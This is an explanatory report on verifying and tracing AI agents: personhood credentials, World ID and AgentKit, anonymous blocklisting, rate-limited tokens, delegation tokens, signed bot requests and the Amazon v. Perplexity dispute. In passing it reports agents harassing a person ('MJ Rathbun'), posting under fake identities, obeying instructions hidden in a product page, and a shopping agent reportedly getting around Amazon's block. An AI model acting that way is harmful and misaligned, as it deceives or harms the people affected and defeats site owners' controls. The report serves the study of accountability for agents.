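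Suppose Ana chooses the iris scan:

1. The Orb photographs her eyes and face to check that she is a real person.
2. It converts the pattern of her irises into a string of data called an iris code.
3. The system compares this code with those of everyone who has already enrolled, and refuses her if it finds a match.
4. The Orb encrypts the images, sends them to her phone and deletes its own copies. Her phone now holds a credential.

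Not all of this can happen on the Orb, because the system has to compare Ana with people who enrolled elsewhere. World's own description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, nevertheless presents it that way. According to a passage from World's white paper, reproduced in World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, raw images need not leave the device, but the Orb transmits iris codes, which World keeps apart from users' profiles and wallet addresses.

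The comparison also has to be very accurate. If two different people's codes match by accident with probability *f*, a newcomer's chance of being wrongly refused is about *Nf*, where *N* is the number of people already enrolled. With 18 million people enrolled, *f* must be below about one in 18 billion to keep wrongful refusals under one in a thousand. If World requires a closer match before refusing someone, it will refuse fewer honest people, but it will also be easier for someone to enrol twice.

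When a forum asks for proof, Ana's phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that her credential belongs to the set of enrolled people, without revealing which one is hers. According to World ID's *Protocol Internals*, an older developer guide, the forum receives this proof, a short value summarising the membership list, the credential type, and a code called a nullifier.

The nullifier prevents Ana from registering twice. *world_id_primitives*, the documentation for World ID's current code, explains that software derives the nullifier from the user, the website and the action. If Ana opens a forum account, her nullifier might be 4F7. If she tries to open another, the software produces 4F7 again, and the forum rejects the second account. At an online shop, she gets an unrelated nullifier, such as B20, so the shop and the forum can't use these codes to discover that they are dealing with the same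 person.

IPTF, a privacy group connected with the Ethereum blockchain, warns that defining the "action" too broadly lets services link their users, while defining it too narrowly defeats the limit. If the forum defined the action as "open an account in December", Ana could open a second one in January.

World released a fourth version of the system in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that this version no longer ties a credential to one device and lets users recover their accounts. It also uses each nullifier only once, to stop sites from tracking people across services. A site can still enforce a limit, because a second attempt at the same action produces a nullifier the site has already accepted.

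### AgentKit: one human, many agents

In March 2026, World launched a test version of AgentKit, which lets a verified person give AI agents proof that a human backs them. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how AgentKit works with x402, a payment system for agents.

Exa's *World AgentKit* describes how Exa, a search service that agents can use, limits each person's free searches. The operator registers the agent's wallet, which holds a cryptographic key, in a blockchain register called AgentBook. When the agent requests a search, Exa sends it a challenge to sign with that key. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous code for the human who registered it. Each human gets 100 free requests a month for each type of service, shared among all their agents. After that, the agents have to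 pay.

Unchained, a crypto news site, reported on a public test in June. Agents could order one of 500 hats, with a limit of one per verified human, so creating more agents did not entitle anyone to more hats. A limit on accounts cannot stop people from using extra agents to get more hats if each copy of an agent can register as a new user.

| A website learns | It does not learn |
|---|---|
| That a verified human registered this agent's wallet | That person's name |
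| Whether the same human registered another agent that has visited | Whether that person is supervising either agent now |
| The wallet's address | Whether the person acts for an employer or a client |
| That the agent holds the wallet's key | Which model it runs on, or what instructions it has |

AgentKit seems to protect privacy less well than World ID, which gives each site a different code for the same person. With AgentKit, Exa looks up the agent's wallet in a shared register, and its description doesn't indicate that the result varies by site. Software published by AgentLair (2026), an e-mail service for agents, also uses the human's code to count each customer's free messages. If every site gets the same code, sites could compare records and work out which agents belong to one person, even when the agents use different wallets. World plans a more advanced version, which may change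 this.

Payments could reveal more about who owns an agent. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* advertises that an agent can use the same wallet to pay and to prove that a human backs it. Anyone can see payments on a public blockchain, and may be able to trace them to an exchange that knows the wallet owner's legal name. This might help someone the agent has harmed, but it would also help a government looking for a dissident, and neither World nor the website could limit who tried to trace the payments.

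### Enrolment, regulators and borrowed identities

By April 2026, more than 18 million people in 160 countries had verified with an Orb, up from 12 million a year earlier, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* That is still only about one person in 450 worldwide, so a general website that admitted only Orb-verified users would turn nearly everyone away.

Regulators have also restricted World. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that World's collection of biometric data from Kenyans in 2023 was illegal, The Defiant reported. Spain ordered World to delete all the iris data it had collected there, and the Spanish data protection authority later issued a formal warning. Authorities in Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea have suspended or investigated the project. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions.

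People have good reason to want their biometric data erased, but if a deletion order makes a system erase everything it holds on someone, it can't recognise that person if they enrol again. Adler and colleagues suggest that users might have a right to be forgotten, but they also warn that the limit of one credential per person becomes harder to enforce if people can easily cancel a credential and get a new one.

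A uniqueness check shows only that Ana enrolled once. Someone else could be using her credential now, because she sold it or a violent partner made her hand it over. Adler and colleagues expect that if people can lend their credentials without anyone noticing, "authentication farms" will emerge, where workers prove that they are human and then pass the accounts to bots. The cost condition for phone numbers would then apply, with *C* as the price a person charges for the use of their identity. At $10, the marketer's scheme would fail, but the fraudster who makes $50 per account would still profit.

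Borrowed identities are harder to exploit than phone numbers because the supply of people is limited and a site can permanently refuse a credential it has banned. A vendor, by contrast, can use one SIM card on hundreds of sites. Account recovery may also discourage buyers, because the seller could use it to take the credential back. Adler and colleagues recommend short expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has control. Each check makes lending harder but also risks locking out honest users.

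Spoofing, or enrolling a person who doesn't exist, is a different risk. It is easiest at the selfie level because AI can generate faces and video that respond to instructions. A site that accepts selfies therefore gets much weaker evidence than one that requires an Orb, even though both use World ID. A dishonest issuer could also create false credentials at any level, and users would need outside audits to detect this.

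### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, set out a more general design in a 2024 paper. They endorse no particular system. They thank a member of Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, and disclose that Altman co-founded the company.

A personhood credential would have to meet two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential.
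- The holder can use a separate pseudonym at each website, and neither the issuer nor the websites can link these pseudonyms to each other or to the holder, even if they pool their records.

The credential does not have to involve biometrics. A state could, for example, offer one to everyone with a tax number and have no way to see where people used it. The design assumes that AI cannot appear in person or break the underlying cryptography. The assumption about cryptography will need regular review as models improve.

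Adler and colleagues want several organizations to issue credentials. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts but not thousands. They accept this looser limit because a single issuer would have too much power and would be hard to escape if it behaved badly. The compromise is sensible for electing a forum moderator or preventing a flood of fake reviews, where a few extra accounts make little difference. It is less suitable for a small code review, where even one extra account matters.

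The main objections concern exclusion, coercion and power. Refugees and others without official documents may be unable to get a credential that requires them. The paper replies that issuers can use different kinds of evidence, and that some people who lack official ID might find a personhood credential easier to get. This works only if websites accept those issuers, and a bank or a large social network may well accept only the two or three most convenient ones.

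The proposed answer to coercion is to make credentials optional. But Adler and colleagues also argue that when trustworthy operators can easily verify their agents, people will become suspicious of unverified ones. They see this as an advantage because it would encourage verification without a law. The same reasoning applies to people. A whistleblower who fears that her credential might be traceable could refuse to use one, but readers might then dismiss her as a bot. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, but say more about the need to manage them than about how.

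Issuers could also favour some websites over others, and websites could use the credentials to enforce unfair rules. Today, someone banned from a site by mistake can usually open another account, but a ban tied to a credential might last for life. Adler and colleagues propose audits, open-source software, minimal data collection and democratic oversight. Critics of World argue more broadly, in The Defiant's summary, that clever cryptography can't remove the risks of building a global identity system on iris scans. The cryptography can hide which websites Ana uses, but it doesn't determine who may enrol or refuse her, or what a future owner of the system will demand.

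### One person, but nobody to sue

A reliable limit on accounts per person would have made some of the 2026 deceptions harder. The agent behind "Lena Brandt" would have needed a second person's credential. The marketer with a thousand accounts could have had only as many as there were people willing to lend their credentials.

MJ Rathbun, however, needed only one account to attack Scott Shambaugh. AgentKit supports OpenClaw, so Rathbun's operator could have registered the agent and let it act as before. GitHub could then have blocked the operator's other registered agents, and perhaps the operator too, without learning the operator's identity. Shambaugh would have learned that one real person had registered the agent, which he already thought likely, but he still would not have known whom to sue.

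World has said it wants AgentKit to become the "accountability layer" for agents that do business on people's behalf, according to Unchained. AgentKit currently provides only part of that accountability. Adler and colleagues are more cautious. They note that legal claims against an agent's principal depend on identifying the principal, which a personhood credential alone does not do. Adding a way to identify the principal would conflict with their own requirement that nobody can trace the credential's holder.

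The responsible party may be a company, like the filter company, which is a principal but can't register with an iris scan. If one of its employees registers the agent, the code points to the employee, who may have had no say over the agent's instructions. A company with 200 willing employees could also claim 200 people's allowances while directing every agent from one office.

An operator who expects trouble can also skip registration, because Exa and Browserbase give registered agents better terms but still serve unregistered ones. Exa lets unregistered agents pay for searches, and Browserbase gives them a standard browser instead of one that bot-protection services recognise.

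## Blocking a user without learning who it is

When a website blocks a Tor exit relay, it blocks everyone who shares that relay's address. Requiring legal names instead would exclude people who can't safely give them. Since 2007, cryptographers have designed systems that let a site block a single misbehaving visitor without learning who it is. Engineers at companies including Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare are now adapting the idea to AI agents.

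### Nymble's two managers

In *Nymble* (2007), Johnson, Kapadia and colleagues proposed a way to block individual Tor users by IP address without showing the address to the website. It relies on two separate managers, each of which knows half of what it would take to identify a visitor. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in a revised *Nymble*, describe how it works. Suppose Ana wants to edit Wikipedia:

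1. Her software contacts the pseudonym manager directly, without Tor, which shows that she controls her IP address. The manager computes a pseudonym from the address but doesn't learn which site she wants to visit.
2. She takes the pseudonym to the nymble manager through Tor and asks for tickets to Wikipedia. This manager sees the pseudonym and the site, but not her address.
3. She receives a day's worth of tickets, each valid for five minutes, which makes 288.
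4. She shows Wikipedia the current ticket. The site can check that it is genuine but can't tell whether it belongs to the same person as an earlier one.

The nymble manager makes the tickets in a chain. It derives each ticket's code from a secret number called a seed, and it runs each seed through a scrambling function to get the next one. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

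Suppose a vandal defaces a Wikipedia article at 10:00 and an administrator complains at 11:00. Wikipedia sends the vandal's ticket to the nymble manager, which returns the seed for the current period. With it, the site can work out the vandal's remaining codes for the day and refuse them. It can't work out the earlier codes, so it still can't link anything the vandal did before 11:00. The vandal's own software also checks the site's blacklist before showing a ticket, and disconnects if it finds a match.

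Because a complaint reveals so little about who the user is, a site can block people for any reason. Tsang and colleagues think this suits Wikipedia, where nobody can define a bad edit in mathematical terms.

Nymble's blocks expire at the end of the day, because IP addresses change hands and a permanent ban would eventually hit someone else. But the site also has to complain on the day of the offence, so an editor who finds a false sentence the next morning can't use Nymble to block whoever wrote it.

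If the two managers collude, they can match Ana's address to the sites she visits. Once a site has complained about one of her tickets, they can also match her address to what she did there. Users would have no way to notice. A court could presumably order both managers to cooperate, but if they erase their records each day as the design requires, they should have nothing left to match when an order arrives a week later. Nymble improves on the single table at anon.penet.fi, but its users still have to trust two organisations not to collude and to erase their records.

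The system needs very little computation. On a laptop of the time, the site took less than a millisecond to check a ticket against 500 blacklist entries, and the nymble manager took about nine milliseconds to make a day's tickets. The whole procedure took about two seconds when the managers and the site ran on a distant machine, mostly because of network delays.

### Blocking without the managers

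Some of the same researchers also designed a system in which nobody can unmask a user. *BLAC* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2008) lets a site put the record of an offending visit on its own blacklist. Each returning visitor then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold a valid credential and that none of the blacklisted visits were theirs. An organisation still has to issue the credentials, but it can't trace how people use them. A site can also choose to exclude only people with a certain number of offences.

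Tsang and colleagues object that letting a third party strip away a user's privacy at any time is too harsh a punishment for misbehaviour. BLAC avoids this but needs far more computation, because each visitor has to prove something about every entry on the blacklist. According to the 2011 *Nymble* paper, Nymble is several orders of magnitude faster than BLAC. It also estimates that verifier-local revocation, another type of scheme, would take tens of seconds of computing per login with a blacklist of 1,000 entries.

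Computers are faster now, but the work still grows with the length of the blacklist. An operator with many agents could exploit this by getting them all banned, since each ban lengthens the list and adds work for every honest visitor.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass limits how much each user can do, so a site has less need to recognise abusive ones. Its developers created it in 2018 to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser.

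Ana's browser picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, along with evidence such as a solved CAPTCHA. The issuer signs the disguised number, much like signing an envelope with carbon paper inside. The browser then removes the disguise and is left with a token, which consists of a number the issuer has never seen and a valid signature. When Ana uses the token, the site checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used that number before. If the issuer gives each person 100 tokens an hour, nobody can make more than 100 requests an hour.

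Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains why websites may want something similar for agents. Agents from one company often share a small range of IP addresses and run the same software, so a site that blocks an attacker may also block thousands of the company's honest customers, just as blocking a Tor exit also blocks its honest users. With Privacy Pass, the company could vouch for each customer and limit how many tokens the customer's agent receives.

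But a site can't cancel tokens after the issuer has handed them out. If it catches an attack by an agent that has 60 tokens left, it can refuse that request but won't recognise the agent's next 60 requests. Issuing tokens one at a time also takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic per 1,000 tokens in the most common version.

### Issue, present, count, refuse

Two newer designs replace the many tokens with a single credential. One, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), lets its holder make up to a fixed number of requests to each site, several at once if necessary, and the site can't link them. Like the tokens, an ARC can't be cancelled early.

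An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a balance that the site can change without seeing it. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, set out the procedure. Suppose Ana's agent compares train fares:

1. **Issue.** The company that runs the agent confirms that Ana is a customer, and the fare site issues a credential worth 100 credits.
2. **Present.** With each request, the agent proves that the credential is valid and holds enough credits. It reveals a one-time code but not the balance.
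3. **Count.** The site checks that the code is new, deducts the price of the request and returns a fresh credential with the remaining credits.
4. **Refuse.** If the site suspects an attack, it returns nothing, and the agent has no usable credential left.

The site can also deduct more credits for suspicious requests, so an agent that behaves oddly runs out sooner. An operator could benefit from copying an ordinary signing key, but not from copying this credential, because the site accepts each one-time code only once. The drawback is that an honest agent has to wait for each new credential before it can make another request.

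Cloudflare measured how much work these designs make for a server:

| Design | Issuing enough for 1,000 requests | Checking one request | Total for 1,000 requests | Can the site cut a user off early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens (fastest version) | 99 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.16 seconds | No |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.74 seconds | No |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.8 ms | 1.8 seconds | Yes |

The server takes about eleven times as long to process ACT as single-use tokens, but this is still less than two milliseconds per request. That seems reasonable for being able to refuse a user who misbehaves.

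### What existed in late 2026

Basic Privacy Pass is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Apple has used it since 2022 to let its devices vouch for their users. Mozilla objects that Apple's version ties access to approved hardware and software. It also has a weakness similar to Nymble's, because the party that vouches for the user and the party that issues the tokens could collude to track people.

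The newer designs are much less settled. The IETF's working group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026, according to the history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had not found an attractive version that would keep requests unlinkable if someone built a powerful quantum computer. Slides from an IETF (2026) meeting show that each request carries a code computed from the credential's secret number plus a small counter. A quantum computer could undo that calculation, and two requests from one credential would then give numbers very close together. Someone could therefore store requests now and link them years later.

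In August, ACT was still an individual proposal that the working group had not endorsed. The same was true of *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), a broader design by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. It grew out of a proposal that Mozilla calls PACT.

MoLE separates vouching for a user from limiting what the user does. An "anchor", such as a VPN company, gives each subscriber an endorsement. A "moderator", usually the website itself, exchanges the endorsement for a credential, which it adjusts based on the user's behavior. The moderator learns that an anchor it trusts has vouched for the user, but not which one. The IETF draft is designed to keep a user's visits unlinkable even if all the other parties collude, a protection Nymble lacks.

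Because of this privacy, a website can't tell which anchor vouched for a newcomer, so it has to give every newcomer the starting allowance that suits the least reliable anchor on its list. It also can't easily see which anchor is letting abusers in. Mozilla suggests that sites could calculate an overall score for each anchor from encrypted reports, without learning which anchor vouched for any particular user.

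Mozilla proposes two options for agents. An agent can use its owner's credentials, so that its misbehaviour uses up the owner's allowance, or an operator can act as an anchor for its own agents, though sites can reject that anchor. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the idea to bots in general. An anchor might require a bot's operator to be a registered company, own a domain name or pay $100. Rescorla and Barnes based their April draft on ARC and switched to MoLE in July, and they warn that the design has not had much security analysis.

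Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system can restrict how many requests a bot makes but doesn't support lists of banned bots or audits of a particular bot's actions, because both require a site to recognise the bot. Their design lets a bot use an endorsement only once per site in each time window, so a site that refuses to renew a credential can keep the bot out until the window ends. After that, the bot can return without being recognised.

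### A secret that leaks when someone posts too often

All these designs rely on a server to keep count. Rate-limiting nullifiers (RLN) also work on networks that have no central server, such as the messaging network Waku. A user joins by paying a deposit and adding a scrambled version of a secret number, a₀, to a public list of members. The user's software then derives a second number, a₁, which changes each period. Suppose the limit is one message per period. The software converts each message into a number, x, and publishes x together with

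y = a₀ + a₁x

It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sender is on the list and calculated y correctly.

Suppose a₀ is 7 and a₁ is 3. The first message gives x = 2, so y = 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. Everyone now knows one point on the user's line, (2, 13), but many lines pass through it. For example, a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 6 also fit.

If the user sends another message in the same period, with x = 5, then y = 7 + 3 × 5 = 22. Two points determine a line, so anyone can recover both numbers:

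a₁ = (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3

a₀ = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7

A user who waits for the next period gets a new a₁, and therefore a new line. One point from each of two lines does not reveal the secret. A system could allow two messages per period by using a curve that takes three points to determine.

Real systems calculate modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With ordinary whole numbers, even one point narrows down a₀. In this example, 13 = a₀ + 2a₁, so a₀ must be odd. Modulo 101, every value of a₀ from 0 to 100 remains possible. For example, a₀ = 8 fits with a₁ = 53, because 8 + 2 × 53 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 13. Real systems use a prime so large that nobody can try every value of a₀.

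As PSE's *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* explains, anyone who recovers the secret can take the user's deposit. In the usual design, they can also recalculate a₁ for earlier periods and link the user's old messages, which Nymble prevents. They still don't learn the user's name.

RLN deals well with copied agents. If an operator gives twenty copies the same secret and two of them post in the same period, the operator loses the deposit. However, *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) points out that the standard design ties each membership to a single key held by one party. A company whose staff shared a membership could lose its deposit if two employees posted in the same period.

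The penalty also applies only to posting too often, because software can count messages but can't tell from the formula whether one of them is a lie. Tsang and colleagues had already criticised anonymous electronic cash on similar grounds. Such systems expose someone who spends the same coin twice, but most kinds of misbehaviour are hard to translate into double spending.

### Repeated abuse and single serious acts

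These tools would have been most useful against the agents that sent Wikimedia's sites millions of automated requests. A site could have limited the load by giving each agent a modest allowance of requests, without investigating who ran the agents. It would also have had to refuse or slow down agents without credentials, since an operator could otherwise avoid the limit by not using them.

These credentials would have done little about "Lena Brandt". An agent with enough credits for two comments could post one under each name, and the credentials are designed to make the comments look unrelated. To prevent this, GitHub would have to limit sign-ups as well as requests, for example with World ID's nullifiers, which stay the same when one person tries to register twice.

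Unlinkability can also hide a pattern of abuse. Cloudflare notes that an attack may be visible only across many requests, while a site using these credentials often has to judge each request separately. If thirty posts each slightly favour one brand of water filter, the credentials won't help anyone discover that they came from the same agent.

MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh consisted of one blog post and one link, so almost any rate limit would have allowed it. If the agent had used ACT, GitHub could have refused to renew its credential after the attack, but Shambaugh still would not have known whom to sue, and the operator would have lost only the remaining credits. RLN puts a money deposit at risk, but the deposit goes to whoever recovers the secret first, not to the person the agent harmed.

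These methods also work only if the credential is scarce, because an operator who can cheaply obtain fifty IP addresses, phone numbers or subscriptions gets fifty allowances.

### Letting several parties open an identity

Under revocable anonymity, a user stays anonymous unless certain named parties agree to reveal who they are. This is meant to provide someone who can be taken to court. *BLACR* (Au, Kapadia and Susilo, 2012) describes earlier schemes in which a third party, possibly several organisations acting together, could identify or link misbehaving users.

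Suppose Ana proves her legal identity to an issuer once. When her agent opens an account on a site, the agent provides an encrypted copy of her identity and a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer checked that identity. The site can store the copy but can't read it. Five organisations, perhaps including a court, a data protection authority and a civil liberties group, each hold a share of the decryption key.

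The formula behind RLN can divide a key in this way. If the key were 7, one organisation could hold the point (2, 13) and another the point (5, 22). They could work out the key together, but not alone. If the formula instead used a curve that takes three points to determine, any three of the five organisations could together reveal the identity.

How many of them should have to agree? Suppose each organisation has a 10% chance of leaking its share, and a separate 10% chance of losing it or refusing a legitimate request:

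| Organisations that must agree | Chance that leaks expose identities | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The calculation that makes three of five look like a good compromise assumes that the organisations fail independently. If all five are in one country, a new law could compel them all at once, and if they use the same software, one flaw could expose every share.

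The best argument for revocable anonymity is that it helps even when someone commits only one serious act. Shambaugh could have asked the organisations to reveal who was behind MJ Rathbun, and the Finnish boy whose details appeared in a dating advertisement could have requested a record that identified the person responsible. Operators who knew they could be identified might also supervise their agents more carefully. As with Chaum's series of mixes, no single administrator or thief could read everything, and the organisations could reject trivial requests.

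The main argument against revocable anonymity is that the power to unmask people exists before anyone has done anything wrong, and users can't be sure how its holders will use it. *BLAC*, by Tsang and colleagues, argues that sites can safely make subjective judgements about misbehaviour when a blocked user stays anonymous. Revocable anonymity loses this advantage. Being unmasked is so much worse than a day's ban that somebody has to define which acts justify it, and a government may include criticism of itself. A whistleblower can't wait to see how the organisations that can unmask her interpret the rules, because once they reveal her name she can't become anonymous again.

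Revocable anonymity therefore seems easier to justify for a company's sales agent than for everyone who posts on a forum. A business that takes people's money can reasonably accept some risk of exposure, and a site could require such credentials only from agents that buy, sell or sign contracts. That rule would not have covered MJ Rathbun, which did none of those things. Extending it to agents that publish would cover attacks like MJ Rathbun's, but it would also cover a dissident who uses an agent to publish banned news.

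The identity on file could be stolen or borrowed, as with South Korea's real-name records, so a court would need other evidence before holding the named person responsible.

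## Identifiers and signed delegation for AI agents

A company that hosts shopping agents for its customers would often like shops to recognise those agents, because a shop that can't tell a customer's agent from an attacker's may block both. An agent identifier, which is a label the shop can verify, would let the shop tell them apart. How much the identifier helps someone the agent has harmed depends on what it points to and who can look that up.

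### What an identifier can point to

Suppose Ana asks a hosted agent to buy a water filter cartridge. She is the principal, and the company that hosts the agent is its operator, which pays a model provider for the AI model. An identifier attached to the order could refer to any of these, or to the particular copy of the agent that placed it.

| The identifier points to | What the shop could do with it | Where it falls short |
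|---|---|---|
| The model | Look up its known faults | Thousands of unrelated agents may run on it |
| The instance (one running copy) | Block that copy alone | The copy may exist for only a few minutes |
| The model provider | Ask it to cut off the agent | The provider may not know what the agent did |
| The operator | Complain to whoever can stop the agent | The operator may have followed a customer's orders |
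| The principal | Establish whose order it was | It exposes Ana, who may not know how the agent behaved |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity* that confusing these levels leads people to solve the wrong problem. Two copies of one model have the same identity at the model level, even if one books flights and the other sends spam. Companies can already identify a running process in a data centre quite reliably, but this gives no assurance about what it will do next.

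Chan and colleagues favour identifying individual instances of an AI system. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching information that others need before dealing with an agent, such as its safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They think this is most worthwhile for agents that make payments or contact people. Their later paper on infrastructure for agents adds "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a legal person.

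The information behind an identifier does not have to be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but in many countries only the authorities and a few others can look up the owner. Similarly, the shop could see a code instead of Ana's name. Only the hosting company could match the code to her, and a court could order it to do so. The company would then hold the same kind of table that Helsingius kept at anon.penet.fi. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, agents should disclose whom they act for, so everyone Ana's agent contacts would learn her name.

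### One purchase, from Ana's approval to the shop's check

People already delegate limited powers to software. When someone lets a calendar app read their e-mail without giving it their password, a system called OAuth usually supplies the app with a token, a piece of data that stands for a limited permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, extends this system to agents by using three tokens. Ana's purchase might go like this:

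1. Ana signs in with an identity provider, such as her e-mail company, which issues a token identifying her.
2. A second token identifies the agent and describes it, including who runs it.
3. Ana approves a delegation token that links the other two and sets limits: one cartridge, from this shop, for at most $60, before midnight.
4. The agent finds a cartridge for $48 and sends the shop its order with the delegation token.
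5. The shop checks that the signatures are valid, that the token has not expired, that Ana has not withdrawn it, and that the order is within its limits. It then accepts the order and keeps a copy of the token.

If the agent tries to spend $75, the shop rejects the order. If Ana later denies authorising a $48 purchase, the shop can produce the token. Ana can also use the token to show that the agent had no authority to spend more than $60.

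The shop might not need Ana's name for these checks. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it. The shop will probably learn who Ana is anyway, because it has to deliver the cartridge.

The token can't show that the agent bought what Ana wanted. She may have asked for "a good one that fits my jug", but the shop's software can check only the price, the quantity and the deadline. If a dishonest seller hides instructions in a product page, the agent could follow them and buy a useless cartridge for $59 with a valid token. South and colleagues suggest translating plain-language instructions into precise permissions, but this helps only with the parts of an instruction that software can test. Otsuka and colleagues say that no current technology solves the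 problem of checking an agent's actions against its user's intentions.

Delegation also gets harder when agents use other agents. Ana's agent might ask another company's agent to compare prices, and that agent might hand the payment to a third. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it has, so if the first agent passes on a limit of $50, the payment agent must not be able to spend $60. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that existing tokens usually fix the permissions at the start. Often only the issuing company's own policy stops a later agent from exceeding an earlier one's limits, so the shop has to trust a company it may never have dealt with.

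### How a website checks an agent's signature

Websites often try to recognise bots by the user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program that sent a request. Anyone can put a false name there. Web Bot Auth replaces it with a digital signature, using a protocol that Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, are drafting for the IETF. When Ana's agent visits the shop, the check works as follows:

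1. The company that hosts the agent has already created a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software signs parts of the request with the private key. These include the shop's domain name and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse the signature at another shop or much later.
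3. The software adds the signature to the request, along with the address of the public key.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that protects its website, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. If the check succeeds, the shop applies whatever rules it has set for that hosting company's agents.

The signature identifies the company that runs the agent, not the user, because all of the company's agents sign with the company's keys, whichever customer they are working for. To find out that Ana sent the agent, the shop would need her account details or the company's records.

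The signature does not establish the service's legal identity either. Anyone who controls a web domain can publish a key there, so a signature from an unfamiliar domain identifies only a pseudonym. MJ Rathbun's operator could have signed every request with a key on an anonymously registered domain. Scott Shambaugh could then have confirmed that the same party sent them all, but not who that party was.

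IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which a service could also publish its agents' purpose and how many requests to expect from them. A shop could compare these statements with what the agents do, and slow down a service whose agents send more requests than it stated.

The protocol was still a working draft in September 2026, although the working group had aimed to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to a guide called *web-bot-auth*. Adoption of agent identifiers more generally seems patchy. The AI Agent Index found published, stable identifiers for only seven of 30 products. Inside companies, according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and the rest let them use people's credentials. A company whose agents use shared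 keys or people's credentials may struggle to establish which agent did something, let alone prove it to an outsider.

### Who is working on standards for tracing agents

At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, engineers discussed whether an identifier should name a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task. A service dealing with the subagent may need to know who made it, what authority it has, or neither.

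The meeting also included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Kühlewind (2026) had requested such a session in May, in a document of the same name, arguing that complex exchanges between agents make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The IETF declined that request in July, but engineers met to discuss the subject in November. Participants in such sessions usually explore whether to start a working group, so a finished standard is probably a long way off.

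A related IETF draft proposes audit records for agents' actions, including financial transactions and long-running tasks. One option is to send the records along with the agents' messages. This could show where a model's output ended up, which the provider's log does not. But it could also collect in one record everything Ana's agent did for her at a dozen services.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also at an early stage when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity that named five areas of work but gave no implementation guidance. In February, NIST's centre for AI standards had started a broader initiative on agents. The survey found no standard from any organisation that covered an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement, and found the largest gaps in long chains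 of delegation.

Researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including traceable identity. They also called for research on infrastructure that would let others identify agents and trace their actions. The principles show wide support for this goal, but they are not binding, and the participants acknowledged that some of the practices behind them are much less mature than others.

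### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over whether a customer's agent must identify itself to a website is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop for users. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon told Perplexity that all agents had to act transparently in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

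Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

Comet's design became central to the case. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) explains that the browser runs on the customer's computer and that only the browser communicates with Amazon. The Assistant reads the displayed page and sends information about it to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next step. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's connection and account. Web Bot Auth is poorly suited to this design because a signing key would have to be on the customer's computer, where the customer might be able to copy it.

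Amazon argues that businesses that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's refusal to take part. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared these businesses to delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. In its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon added that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong.

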